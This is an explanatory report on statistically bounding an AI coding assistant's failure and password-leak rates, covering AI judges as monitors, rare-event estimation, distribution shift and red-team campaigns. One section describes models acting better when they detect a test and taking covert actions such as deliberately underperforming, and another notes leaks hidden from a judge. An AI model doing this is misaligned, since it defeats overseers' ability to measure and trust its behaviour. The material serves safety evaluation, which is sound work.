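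A skilled attack can be far more informative than a list of prompts. In Kaur's illustrative example, a red-team campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then shifts the odds ninefold towards safety, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would at the 0.1% rate. If the campaign instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To measure the 90%, a developer needs a positive control, meaning a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. The control can mislead if the system under test behaves differently when it detects a test.

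An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each to the previous reply, has run one campaign. Counting it as a hundred independent trials would greatly overstate the evidence.

### Using the judge as a screen

Having people review 30,000 tasks is expensive. If an AI judge marks them all first, reviewers need to check only the tasks it flags. The company then needs a bound on the number of failures the judge might have missed.

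With sensitivity s, each task has a chance of s × r of containing a failure that the judge flags and reviewers confirm. If they confirm none in N tasks,

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (N × s).

For a limit of 1 in 10,000 and a sensitivity of 90%, N is about 33,300 tasks. A judge with a 4% false positive rate will flag about 1,330 of them even if the assistant never leaks a password, so reviewers may read all 1,330 and find no leaks.

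| Limit | Tasks to read without a judge | Tasks for the judge to mark | False alarms to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 300 | 330 | 13 |
| **0.1%** | 3,000 | 3,330 | 133 |
| **0.01%** | 30,000 | 33,300 | 1,330 |
| **0.001%** | 300,000 | 333,000 | 13,300 |

The screen reduces human reading by a factor of about 22. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, it doesn't require the company to know the false positive rate, since false alarms only add to the reviewers' work. The correction would be too imprecise to use here, because chance variation in the flagged rate alone would give it a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points, twelve times the limit.

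The reviewers described earlier wrongly mark 0.5% of acceptable tasks as failures, so they would report six or seven leaks among 1,330 false alarms. The company therefore needs to check every apparent leak a second time. That check might dismiss a real leak, so the s in the formula has to be the sensitivity of the whole process, including the judge, the reviewers and the second check.

### Failures the judge has never met

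The company doesn't know the judge's sensitivity exactly. Suppose it has 50 known password leaks and the judge catches 45. If the company splits the 5% error equally between this measurement and the main test, the exact lower confidence limit on sensitivity is about 78%, and the 3 in the formula becomes 3.7. The number of tasks then rises from 33,300 to about 47,200. This increase is manageable, but the calculation assumes that the 50 leaks resemble the ones that will happen in use.

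Most of the 50 will be planted or old leaks, which may well be easier to catch. Broadwater and Broadwater found that their judge caught only 76% of the responses one of them had marked unsafe in a set of 200, even though those failures were fairly common. A judge's sensitivity to an unfamiliar kind of failure could be much lower.

Suppose the assistant could leak passwords in a way nobody has seen before, such as by hiding them in an error report, and the judge catches only 5% of these leaks. If the judge finds no leaks in 33,300 tasks, the upper bound on the rate of these leaks is about 0.18%, eighteen times the limit. If the judge never catches them, no number of judged tasks can bound their rate.

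Reading a random sample of the tasks that the judge passed helped with the 2% claim, but it doesn't solve this problem. If reviewers read 1,000 such tasks and find no leaks, leaks could still make up 0.3% of all passed tasks. Reviewers would have to read about 30,000 passed tasks to bound that rate at 1 in 10,000, so using the judge wouldn't reduce their work.

A detector that doesn't depend on recognising suspicious code would help. The company could run the finished code in a sealed environment with a fake password and record any outgoing message that contains the password. This would catch many disguised leaks, though it would miss code that encrypts the password or waits a week before sending it. Without such a detector, the company should limit its claim to the kinds of leak that its calibration set covers.

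### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Another approach, called importance sampling, is to make the rare failure common on purpose and then correct the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., April 2026) uses it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular query.

They first record the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, on safe and unsafe examples. Adding the average difference between the two to the activations while the model writes makes harmful answers more likely. They sample answers from this unsafe version and have a judge mark them. Each harmful answer then gets a weight that reflects how much less likely the original model was to write it:

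estimate = (1 ÷ number of samples) × sum over harmful answers of (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe model).

Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the unsafe version gives it 1 time in 5. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the answer should appear about 100 times, each with a weight of 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 samples from the original model, the answer would probably not appear.

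If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, the weights vary widely and the estimate becomes unreliable. The method therefore tunes how strongly to alter the model, how much to blend the altered model with the original, and at what point in an answer to switch to the original.

Angell and colleagues tested five open models on 313 plainly harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Importance sampling generally produced the same estimates as direct sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. The direct samples also showed that a single answer can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once in its most predictable setting, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random attempts.

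The check covers only rates high enough to measure by direct sampling. With 10,000 answers per query, the direct estimate of a rate much below 1 in 10,000 is usually zero, and the comparison left out queries where that estimate was zero. The comparison therefore doesn't confirm the paper's far smaller estimates, such as 5 in a trillion.

A developer would need access to the model's internals, which it normally has for its own model. It is harder to ensure that the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. If it hardly ever produces some kind of harm that the original can produce, the estimate will usually be too low, and the data will not reveal the error. The judge's false alarms can also greatly inflate the estimate. A harmless answer that both versions are equally likely to write has a weight of 1, so wrongly flagging one such answer in 500 samples adds 0.2 percentage points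 to the estimate, which is twenty times a true rate of 1 in 10,000.

Estimating the coding assistant's leak rate would mean averaging over a random sample of real tasks, and a few dangerous tasks could dominate the average. When Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times, the estimated risk often changed by orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The experiments also used single questions and models that don't reason before answering. The weight is the product of one ratio for every word or word fragment, so small differences between the two versions can compound quickly in a long coding task.

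### Reaching a rare event in steps

Multilevel splitting breaks one very unlikely event into a series of fairly likely steps. If half the samples reach the first level, half of those reach the second, and so on for 20 levels, the chance of reaching the last is about 1 in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) presents a version for language models.

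One method estimates how often random inputs make a model choose a particular target token (a word or word fragment) as its next output. It scores a population of simulated activations by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice. It discards the activations that score below a cutoff and copies the rest. It then makes small random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that takes a copy below the current cutoff. These steps repeat until the target token is the top choice. The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each step.

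Parulekar and Liu tested events with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion, on models with one, two and four layers. They compared their estimates with counts from about 4.3 billion random inputs. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion would occur only about four times in that many inputs, so the count-based estimate of its probability has a standard error of about 48%.

Rare-event estimates are hard to score because a method can miss the event completely and return zero, where the usual measures of relative error are undefined. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and has a setting for how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. At one setting, the penalty for a tenfold underestimate is nearly five times the penalty for a tenfold overestimate.

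Which method did better depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, multilevel splitting outperformed the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, the earlier method did better because its estimates tended to be too high. The heavier penalty is usually the better choice for a safety case, but an estimate that tends to be too high is still not an upper bound.

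The simulated activations come from a distribution fitted to real ones, so the result depends on how well that distribution describes extreme cases. Some simulated activations may not correspond to any text a user could type. The tests also covered only single tokens, but whether a program leaks a password depends on the whole program. Parulekar and Liu say that the method is not a way to certify safety.

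### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Extreme value theory extrapolates from the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a flood worse than any on record. To apply it to a language model, an evaluator estimates the risk of each test query, looks at how quickly queries become rarer as the risk rises, and extends that pattern to a larger number of queries.

Suppose that, of 10,000 random test queries, 100 carry a risk of harm above 1 in 10,000, ten a risk above 1 in 1,000, and one a risk above 1 in 100. Each tenfold increase in risk makes such queries ten times scarcer. If the pattern continues, 1 query in 100,000 carries a risk above 1 in 10. The chance that n new queries include at least one that dangerous is

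1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^n,

which is about 63% for 100,000 queries and almost 100% for a million.

As Angell and colleagues explain, Erik Jones and colleagues proposed this kind of forecast for language models in 2025. Sampling enough answers to measure each query's risk took too much computation, so they substituted the probability of one fixed harmful answer. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling instead. They randomly selected 30% of 7,725 rephrased requests and used them to predict the worst risks among the other 70%. The predictions were reliable at several levels of risk.

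This was an easy test, because the unseen set was little more than twice the size of the first. Also, with 25 versions of each request and a random split, most requests would have had versions in both sets. The company would have to extrapolate much further, perhaps from 10,000 test tasks to 1,000,000 real ones. In the example above, the end of the pattern depends on a single query. A separate group of dangerous queries that was too rare to appear in the test would not follow the pattern.

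### Why testing alone runs out

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago with aircraft and railways. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) start from requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. They defend this figure as reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But they argue that nobody can show that a complex program meets the requirement.

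Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid this problem. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later testing finds rarer faults, and fixing them improves the program less. In one command and control system, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units, while total testing rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out takes more testing.

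In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long such tests would take. If a system has a 1 in a billion chance of failing in a ten-hour mission, testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

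Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that handle few inputs and can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day could be tested to the same standard in about 1.3 years. The coding assistant is closer to this exception than to an aircraft, since the company can run thousands of copies at once. But Butler and Finelli also note that somebody must decide whether each answer is correct, which can take longer than producing it. The judge makes that decision for the assistant, and if it misses a kind of failure, it will miss it in every copy.

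Testing with a good judge can support a limit of 1 in 10,000. RobotCorp's limit is too low to support this way. If its agent makes 10,000 code changes, the limit is about 1 in 100 million per change, which would take about 300 million clean trials to support.

### Adding what is already known

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining tests with other evidence would raise the level of reliability that people could demonstrate, but not by enough. Conservative Bayesian inference is a later attempt to combine them rigorously. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate before testing starts. With few or no failures in the data, the result depends heavily on those probabilities, which nobody can really justify.

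Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, require much less of the assessor, who states a goal for the failure rate and their confidence before testing that the system meets it. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

For a clean test, the least favourable case is easy to describe. If the system meets the goal, it only just meets it. If it doesn't, its rate is just above the limit in the claim, where a bad system is most likely to produce a clean result. With θ for the prior confidence, g for the goal and p for the limit, the confidence after n clean tasks is

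θ(1 − g)^n ÷ [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that passwords leak in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. Before testing, it is 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000, because a simple program blocks the assistant's code from contacting unapproved servers. Setting the formula to 95% and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ] ÷ (p − g) = ln(2.11) ÷ 0.00009 ≈ 8,300.

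The company needs 8,300 clean tasks instead of 30,000. If it uses the judge as a screen with 90% sensitivity, it needs about 9,200, with about 370 false alarms to check. A less confident company needs more:

| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean tasks needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| **10%** | 57,100 |
| **50%** | 32,700 |
| **90%** | 8,300 |
| **95%** | None |

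The method therefore saves work only if prior confidence is above about 56%. Unlike the rule of three, it gives a probability that this particular system's failure rate is below the limit, if the stated prior is sound.

Zhao and colleagues developed the method for self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than American drivers did in 2013, the rule of three requires about 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer than those drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. No number of miles without a death can support a claim that the car is more than a hundred times safer, because the assessor stated no belief about death rates below that level.

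A single failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed. In the least favourable case, a system that meets the goal would now be one that almost never fails, so the failure is strong evidence that the goal hasn't been met. The calculation therefore needs a lowest plausible failure rate. If the company sets this at 1 in 100 million and finds one leak, it needs about 100,000 tasks with no further leaks, twelve times as many as before. If it allows for a rate of zero, no number of tasks is enough. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) also finds that, under some conservative priors, even an infinite amount of failure-free operation can't compensate for one failure.

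The assessor may also doubt that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) treats this doubt in the same way. The assessor states how confident they are that the tests are independent or correlated, and the method finds the lowest final confidence that fits those beliefs.

The prior confidence is much harder to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the share of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that had no safety faults. Engineers may have such a record for a simple program that blocks outgoing connections, but they usually don't have one for a new AI model. A company using this method should therefore probably base its prior on the blocking program, not on the model's apparent good behavior.

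Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too demanding to verify in practice. For a limit of one failure per billion hours, the rule of three requires about 340,000 years of operation without failure by a single copy. Even with 90% prior confidence that the rate is a hundred times below that limit, the method requires about 86,000 years.

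## When deployment differs from the test

The bounds in the last two sections apply to the volunteers' tasks the company tested, but its claim is about the tasks all its customers will complete after release. Statisticians call a difference between the cases tested and those met in use a distribution shift. A larger sample does not reduce the error from a shift.

### Four changes and what each one breaks

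| What changes | Example | What it breaks | What still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The inputs** | Customers ask for more login code than the volunteers did | The overall failure rate, and often the judge's overall error rates | Rates within each type of task |
| **How often the system fails** | An update makes the same mistakes more common | Old human counts, and the share of flags that are real | The judge's sensitivity and false positive rate |
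| **The judge's errors** | New code looks less suspicious to the judge | Any correction that uses the old error rates | A fresh human count |
| **Behavior under test** | The assistant takes more care when it detects a benchmark | Every failure rate measured in the test | Observations of real use |

The company's stratified review found defects in 6% of tasks involving logins, permissions or stored data, and in 0.5% of the rest. The first group made up a tenth of the staged release, which gave an overall failure rate of 1.05%. If it makes up 30% of what customers request, the overall rate rises to 2.15% and the claim is false, even though the failure rate for each type of task hasn't changed.

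Suppose the tasks stay the same but failures become twice as common, rising from 1% to 2%, and the new failures look like the old ones. The judge's flagged rate rises from 4.86% to 5.72%, and the Rogan-Gladen correction correctly gives 2%. The old human count would still give 1%. A method that assumes 18.5% of flags are real, as in the test, would give about 1.2%, because the true share has risen to 31%.

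A change in the judge's errors has the opposite effect. If the flagged rate is 4.86%, the failure rate is 1.0% if the false positive rate is still 4%, but 2.1% if the false positive rate has fallen to 3%. The company can't distinguish these cases from the flagged rate alone. Reviewers who read a random sample of the new tasks could, because their count doesn't depend on the judge.

### When the correction survives a shift

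Lee and colleagues say that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains unbiased when the calibration set and the judged outputs come from different distributions. According to Fiedler, this requires the judge's verdict to depend only on whether the output is truly a failure. The length, style and topic of the outputs can change, as long as they don't affect the judge's chance of error.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested the claim on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. The experiment varied the share of calibration pairs in which the first answer was better from 30% to 70%, and kept that share at about 51% in the judged set. The correction's average error stayed below 0.7 percentage points. The paper's own method, which learns what label a given judge score usually corresponds to, was wrong by 14 points at either extreme. But the experiment satisfies the condition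 by design, because changing only the balance of labels doesn't change the judge's error rates within each label.

Real shifts often change the judge's overall false positive rate, which the correction assumes is fixed. Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures in every type of task but wrongly flags 13% of acceptable login code and 3% of other acceptable code. Its overall false positive rate in the staged release is about 4%. If login tasks rise from 10% to 30% of the total, the true failure rate is 2.15%, but the correction gives about 4.3%. If they fall to 2%, the true rate is 0.6%, but the correction gives a negative number. The judge's accuracy on each type of task is the same throughout, so correcting each type with its own false positive rate would give the right answer in both cases.

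Fiedler derives the error from using another system's calibration. With failures as positives, it is

error in the estimate = [(1 − failure rate) × gap in false positive rate + failure rate × gap in sensitivity] ÷ assumed J,

where each gap is the true value minus the assumed one. Since the false positive rate matters far more than sensitivity when failures are rare, the company should worry most about its judge becoming less suspicious of acceptable code, even though this looks like an improvement.

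### One judge, two models

Fiedler's case study shows how large the error can be. He used questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, so he knew which answers were right. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote out their reasoning. Another model, Mistral Large, judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer, without seeing the final choice. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

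On the biology questions, the judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Most of the difference came from false alarms. The judge wrongly flagged about 25% of Gemma's correct answers and 1% of Qwen's. It caught 35% of Gemma's wrong answers and 40% of Qwen's.

Fiedler then imagined a team that already had labels for Qwen and wanted to evaluate Gemma without collecting more. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 13 points behind. Correcting both models' results with the judge's error rates on Qwen put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Gemma's corrected failure rate was about 76%, while its true rate was 23%. Under his formula, the extra false alarms alone account for about 48 points of that error.

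Finding no clear difference between a judge's error rates on two systems is weak evidence that the rates are the same. On the maths questions, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero, so the shared correction looked much safer there. It still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, when the two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points.

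In Fiedler's simulations, where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was more biased than the raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true value less often. Switching to PPI++ doesn't help if the labels still come from another model, because the only weight that could remove the bias turns PPI++ into the Rogan-Gladen correction.

A company releasing version 1.1 of its assistant could make the same mistake by reusing version 1.0's calibration set. The gap was measured on small models answering exam questions, so its size may not carry over to code. Two versions of one assistant may also resemble each other more than Gemma and Qwen do. The company would need labels for version 1.1 to measure its own gap.

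### Safety judges under attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined how accurately judges decide whether a model's answer is harmful, and how that accuracy changed with the attack, the model and the topic. Four open models answered 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, under five methods of attack, including simply repeating the request. Four safety judges then marked the answers.

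People labelled 6,642 answers in two batches of 2,370 and 4,272. The paper gives the total as 6,442 in one place, which doesn't match the batch sizes. The labellers judged 1,437 answers (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless. The paper swaps these percentages and describes the set as relatively balanced.

For its main comparison, the study selected 2,746 answers, half of them harmful. Many judges scored close to 50%, about the same as guessing. The same judge's accuracy on answers to plain repeated requests ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for a larger Gemma model. On a balanced set, J is twice the accuracy minus one, so these figures correspond to a J of about −0.10 and 0.16. Changing the threshold for flagging an answer didn't fix the judges' poor accuracy.

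People labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, so these accuracies don't describe everything a model writes. The answers StrongREJECT had passed were mostly refusals and other harmless replies. Most judges would get those right, so their accuracy on all answers would be much higher. A fairly accurate judge can also have a high share of false flags, as in the running example.

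Because of this selection, the study also can't measure how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed. Part of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of harm. The labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its malicious code would never run, and a judge built to a different standard could reasonably label such an answer differently.

There is stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that a second judge may add little once a first has flagged an answer under attack. Agreement among judges did not protect against error either, since on several topics they were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

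The study also includes an easier benchmark of the 41 topics on which judges did best. This raises their average accuracy to 70%, from 57% according to the text or 53% according to a caption. The easier set is useful for comparing attacks, but a safety case that relies on it doesn't cover the other 59 topics, which users can still ask about.

### Checking an old calibration with new labels

Landesberg and Narayan propose a test of whether a judge's calibration carries over to a new system. The evaluator first uses outputs with reference scores to estimate the reference score to expect for each score the judge gives. The evaluator then collects 50 to 200 reference scores for the new system and averages the differences between the actual and expected scores. If the average clearly differs from zero, the evaluator recalibrates or declines to report a level for that system.

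The experiment used 4,961 prompts and five set-ups. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a cheap model, and the reference scores came from GPT-5. The experiment therefore shows whether a cheap judge tracks an expensive one, but it doesn't show that either agrees with people.

A calibration learned on Llama 3.3 70B passed the test for an identical copy, for a larger Llama model and for the same model with a different prompt. It failed for a version told to give confusing, unhelpful answers, which the calibrated judge overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate experiment on programming problems, GPT-4o mini overrated its own solutions by 0.065, even after calibration. A company that uses the same model as both assistant and judge could have this problem too.

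The test detects large errors like these well, but a pass doesn't prove that the calibration still works. A judge that flags login code too often and everything else too rarely can have an average error of zero. The test is also weak when the failure limit is low. Suppose the company labels 200 new acceptable outputs and the judge wrongly flags eight of them, exactly the old rate of 4%. The true false positive rate could plausibly be 2%, and a flagged rate of 4.86% would then mean more than 3% failures.

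The company would need about 2,200 labelled acceptable outputs to have an 80% chance of noticing that the false positive rate had fallen from 4% to 3%. Counting failures directly takes 2,000 labels. For a limit as low as 2%, checking that an old calibration still holds can therefore take more labels than counting failures without it.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reached a similar result with a different kind of check. Eight small open models judged answers to eight kinds of task, including maths, summaries and code, by giving each answer a probability of being correct. Afrin and Shihab fitted an adjustment to these probabilities on one kind of task and applied it to another, for 448 combinations of model and task pair.

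They also derived a rule that rejects an adjustment only when its error on the new task must exceed a set limit. The rule kept its guarantee, but in simulations with 1,024 labels from each task it detected only about 13% of the adjustments whose error exceeded the limit. Fitting a new adjustment with 16 labels from the new task was more useful. It made the probabilities worse than the raw ones in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for an adjustment borrowed from another task.

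Those two figures come from different types of adjustment, so comparing them exaggerates the benefit of local labels. When both figures use the simpler type, the harm rate falls from 13% to 9%, and the intervals overlap heavily. When both use the more flexible type, it falls from 34% to 12%. Each test used only 24 answers, and the labels came from fixed rules and a small model instead of people. Local labels probably help, but 16 are too few to support a claim about a 2% failure rate.

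### Reweighting the test to match deployment

If only the mix of tasks has changed, the company can correct for it without new labels. Importance weighting gives each tested task a weight:

weight = share of such tasks in deployment ÷ share of such tasks in the test.

If risky tasks rise from 10% to 30% of the total, each risky task gets a weight of 3 and each ordinary task a weight of 0.78. This gives the 2.15% calculated above. The company can also work backwards to find how far the share of risky tasks can rise before its claim fails. With the results of the stratified review, the upper bound reaches 2% when risky tasks make up about 20% of the total. The company can compare that figure with the share of risky tasks in its customers' actual requests, without having to judge whether any code is defective.

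Unequal weights cost precision, because a few tasks with large weights can dominate the estimate. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights.

For a simple random sample of 2,000 tasks from the staged release, the weights above give an effective sample size of about 1,385. Suppose instead that one type of task made up 0.1% of the test but makes up 10% of deployment. The sample would contain about two of these tasks, each with a weight of 100, and the effective sample size would be about 185.

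If the sample contains none of these tasks, the remaining tasks all have the same weight and the effective sample size returns to the full 2,000, even though the test misses a tenth of the deployment. Effective sample size measures only how unequal the weights are, so the company has to check separately that every type of task in deployment also appears in the test.

Afrin and Shihab's experiment had this problem. A simple program could tell the two kinds of task apart from their text almost perfectly, so there was no overlap between them. Yet the weights were nearly equal, with an effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24. The average error was 0.362 with or without weighting. In an artificial test where the two sets did overlap, the same procedure reduced the error from 0.324 to 0.256, about as well as the exact weights did.

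Landesberg and Narayan had a related problem when they reweighted one model's old answers to predict another model's performance. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the sample to over 80%, but the method still ranked pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. This was partly because the old model seldom wrote the kind of answer typical of the new one, and partly because the probabilities needed for the weights were unreliable. Even for an identical copy of the model, the raw weights, which should have been equal, gave an effective sample size of 26% rather than 100%. For the coding assistant, it's much safer to run the new version on old requests and label what it writes.

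Besides overlap, the chance of failure within each type of task must be the same in deployment as in the test. If customers' login systems are more complicated than the volunteers', a weight based on "login code" won't correct for the difference. The company can define narrower types, but then it has fewer labels for each.

### What no reweighting can repair

Reweighting changes how much each tested task counts. It can't provide results for tasks that nobody tested, or show whether the judge has started to make different mistakes or how the assistant behaves when it isn't being tested.

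Afrin and Shihab prove a general version of this limit with a small example. Two deployments have identical inputs and identical scores from every judge, but a quarter of the answers are correct in one and three quarters in the other. A method that uses only unlabelled data must give the same estimate for both, so it will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. More unlabelled data can't help, because it would look the same in both deployments.

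The company likewise sees a flagged rate of 4.86% without knowing whether the judge's false positive rate is 4% or 3%. It can collect labels from deployment, or state an assumption about the judge and work out what follows if the assumption is wrong.

### Allowing for a range of judge errors

A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation under a stated range of assumptions. (The name has nothing to do with a judge's sensitivity.) For the Rogan-Gladen correction, the highest failure rate comes from the lowest false positive rate and the lowest sensitivity in the range:

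highest failure rate = (flagged rate − lowest false positive rate) ÷ (lowest sensitivity − lowest false positive rate).

With a flagged rate of 4.86%, the results are:

| False positive rate in deployment | Failure rate if sensitivity is 90% | Failure rate if sensitivity is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| **4%** | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| **3.5%** | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| **3%** | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| **2%** | 3.3% | 4.2% |

These figures leave out sampling error, which would raise all of them. Even without it, the estimate exceeds 2% if the false positive rate drops below about 3.1% while sensitivity stays at 90%. The company would have to argue that its judge's false positive rate will stay within one percentage point of the measured value. It would need good evidence for this, because Fiedler's judge had false positive rates of 1% and 25% on two models' answers to the same questions.

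Reviewing the flagged tasks makes the claim much less fragile. In the sorted review described earlier, people checked the flagged tasks and confirmed failures in 0.9% of all tasks. The failure rate is this figure divided by the judge's sensitivity, whatever the false positive rate, so it stays below 2% as long as sensitivity is above 45%. Allowing for chance in the number of confirmed failures, sensitivity must be above about 52%.

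If the company reviews the flags from a random sample of deployment tasks in the same way, it only has to defend the claim that its judge catches more than about half of all failures. This is far easier than defending a false positive rate to within one percentage point, but the claim could still be false for a new kind of defect.

The range should come from evidence, such as the judge's error rates on several earlier versions of the assistant and several groups of customers. If a company picks the range after seeing which values let it pass, passing is not evidence that the assistant is safe.

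### Tasks unlike anything tested

Some deployment tasks will have no counterpart in the test. A customer may start using a programming language that none of the volunteers used. If a share u of tasks is of this kind, and the company knows nothing about how often the assistant fails on them, the worst case is that it always does:

overall bound = (1 − u) × bound for tested kinds of task + u.

The untested share therefore adds at most u to the bound. The direct count of 2,000 tasks gave a bound of 1.45%, so the overall bound stays within 2% only if untested tasks make up no more than about 0.56% of the total. That is about 5,600 of the 1,000,000 tasks, and one large new customer could easily bring more than that.

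Assuming that the assistant always fails on unfamiliar tasks is very pessimistic. If the company could show that it fails on at most 20% of them, the allowance would rise to about 3% of all tasks. But evidence for the 20% limit would have to come from unfamiliar tasks. The company could, for example, hold back several programming languages during development and measure the failure rate on those. This is useful evidence if the held-back languages are about as unfamiliar as the ones customers will bring.

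The untested share of tasks must be much smaller when the claim is about a rare failure. Claiming that the assistant leaks passwords in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks would require that fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks be of an untested kind, even if the assistant never leaked a password on the tested kinds.

Narrowing the deployment often takes less work than extending the test. The company could have the assistant decline tasks in programming languages the company hasn't tested, or exclude those tasks from the claim and tell customers so. It can automatically enforce a rule about programming languages, but not one about a vague category such as "unusual tasks", because people would disagree about which tasks belong to it.

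### When the system recognises a test

Everything so far assumes that the assistant writes the same code for the same request, whether or not it is being tested. But an AI system may notice clues that it is being tested, such as an artificial file name or a task that seems designed to tempt it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If the system behaves better as a result, its failure rate will be higher in deployment than in the test, even if reviewers measure the test rate perfectly.

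In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they suspected they were being tested. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

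A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the assistant recognises a share a of the test tasks and never mistakes real work for a test. Then

measured failure rate = (1 − a) × real failure rate + a × failure rate when it recognises a test.

If the assistant makes no mistakes on tasks it recognises as tests, a measured error rate of 1% means a real rate of 2% when it recognises half the tasks and 5% when it recognises four fifths. With the 1.45% bound, the company's claim holds only if the assistant recognises fewer than about 27% of the tasks.

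The company can't measure *a* directly. Counting how often the assistant mentions a test in its reasoning gives some idea, but the assistant can recognise a test without saying so. It may also mention the possibility and then behave as usual.

The effect should depend on the kind of failure. An assistant that doesn't understand a security flaw will probably write it both in tests and in real use. One that can write safe code, but switches off a security check to finish sooner, could more easily behave differently when it suspects that somebody will look. The company could group the failures by cause to see how much of its 1% is open to this problem.

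More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests. Lim and Neo's method of continuing real coding sessions helps, but sessions that look realistic to one model may look artificial to another. Sampling from real use avoids this problem, provided the assistant can't tell which tasks people will review. The company's staged release has this advantage over a benchmark.

The company could also compare the two settings by having the assistant repeat a random sample of real tasks in its test environment and giving reviewers both sets of code without saying which is which. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 1% failure rate in the test and a 2% rate in real use, the company would need roughly 1,800 tasks in each setting if it treated the two sets of results as independent. Pairing the results by task may reduce that number. A difference would be clear evidence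 of a problem with the test, though the cause might be a missing file or tool instead of evaluation awareness.

### Labels from deployment

Human labels on a random sample of deployment tasks account for all four changes at once. The tasks appear in their real proportions, the assistant is doing real work, and reviewers count its failures without relying on the judge. The result covers only the period and customers sampled, so the company has to repeat the labeling as time passes and its customers change.

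It also comes late, because some customers must use the assistant before anyone can label its output. The company could limit the harm by first releasing version 1.0 to 5% of its customers, chosen at random instead of by asking for volunteers. If they use it as much as everyone else, they will complete about 50,000 tasks in three months. At a 1% failure rate, about 500 of those tasks would contain serious defects, and at the earlier rate of one exploit per 400 defects, attackers would exploit about one.

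Random selection removes the difference between volunteers and typical customers, although some of those selected may refuse. Tasks are still clustered within customers, so choosing individual programmers across many companies would be better than choosing a few whole companies, if employers allow it.

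## When the judge also filters or trains the system

So far the judge has only measured the coding assistant. The company could also use the judge to protect customers by blocking every task it flags, or to improve the assistant by rewarding code the judge passes. Both uses change which failures reach customers, so the failure rate measured earlier no longer applies.

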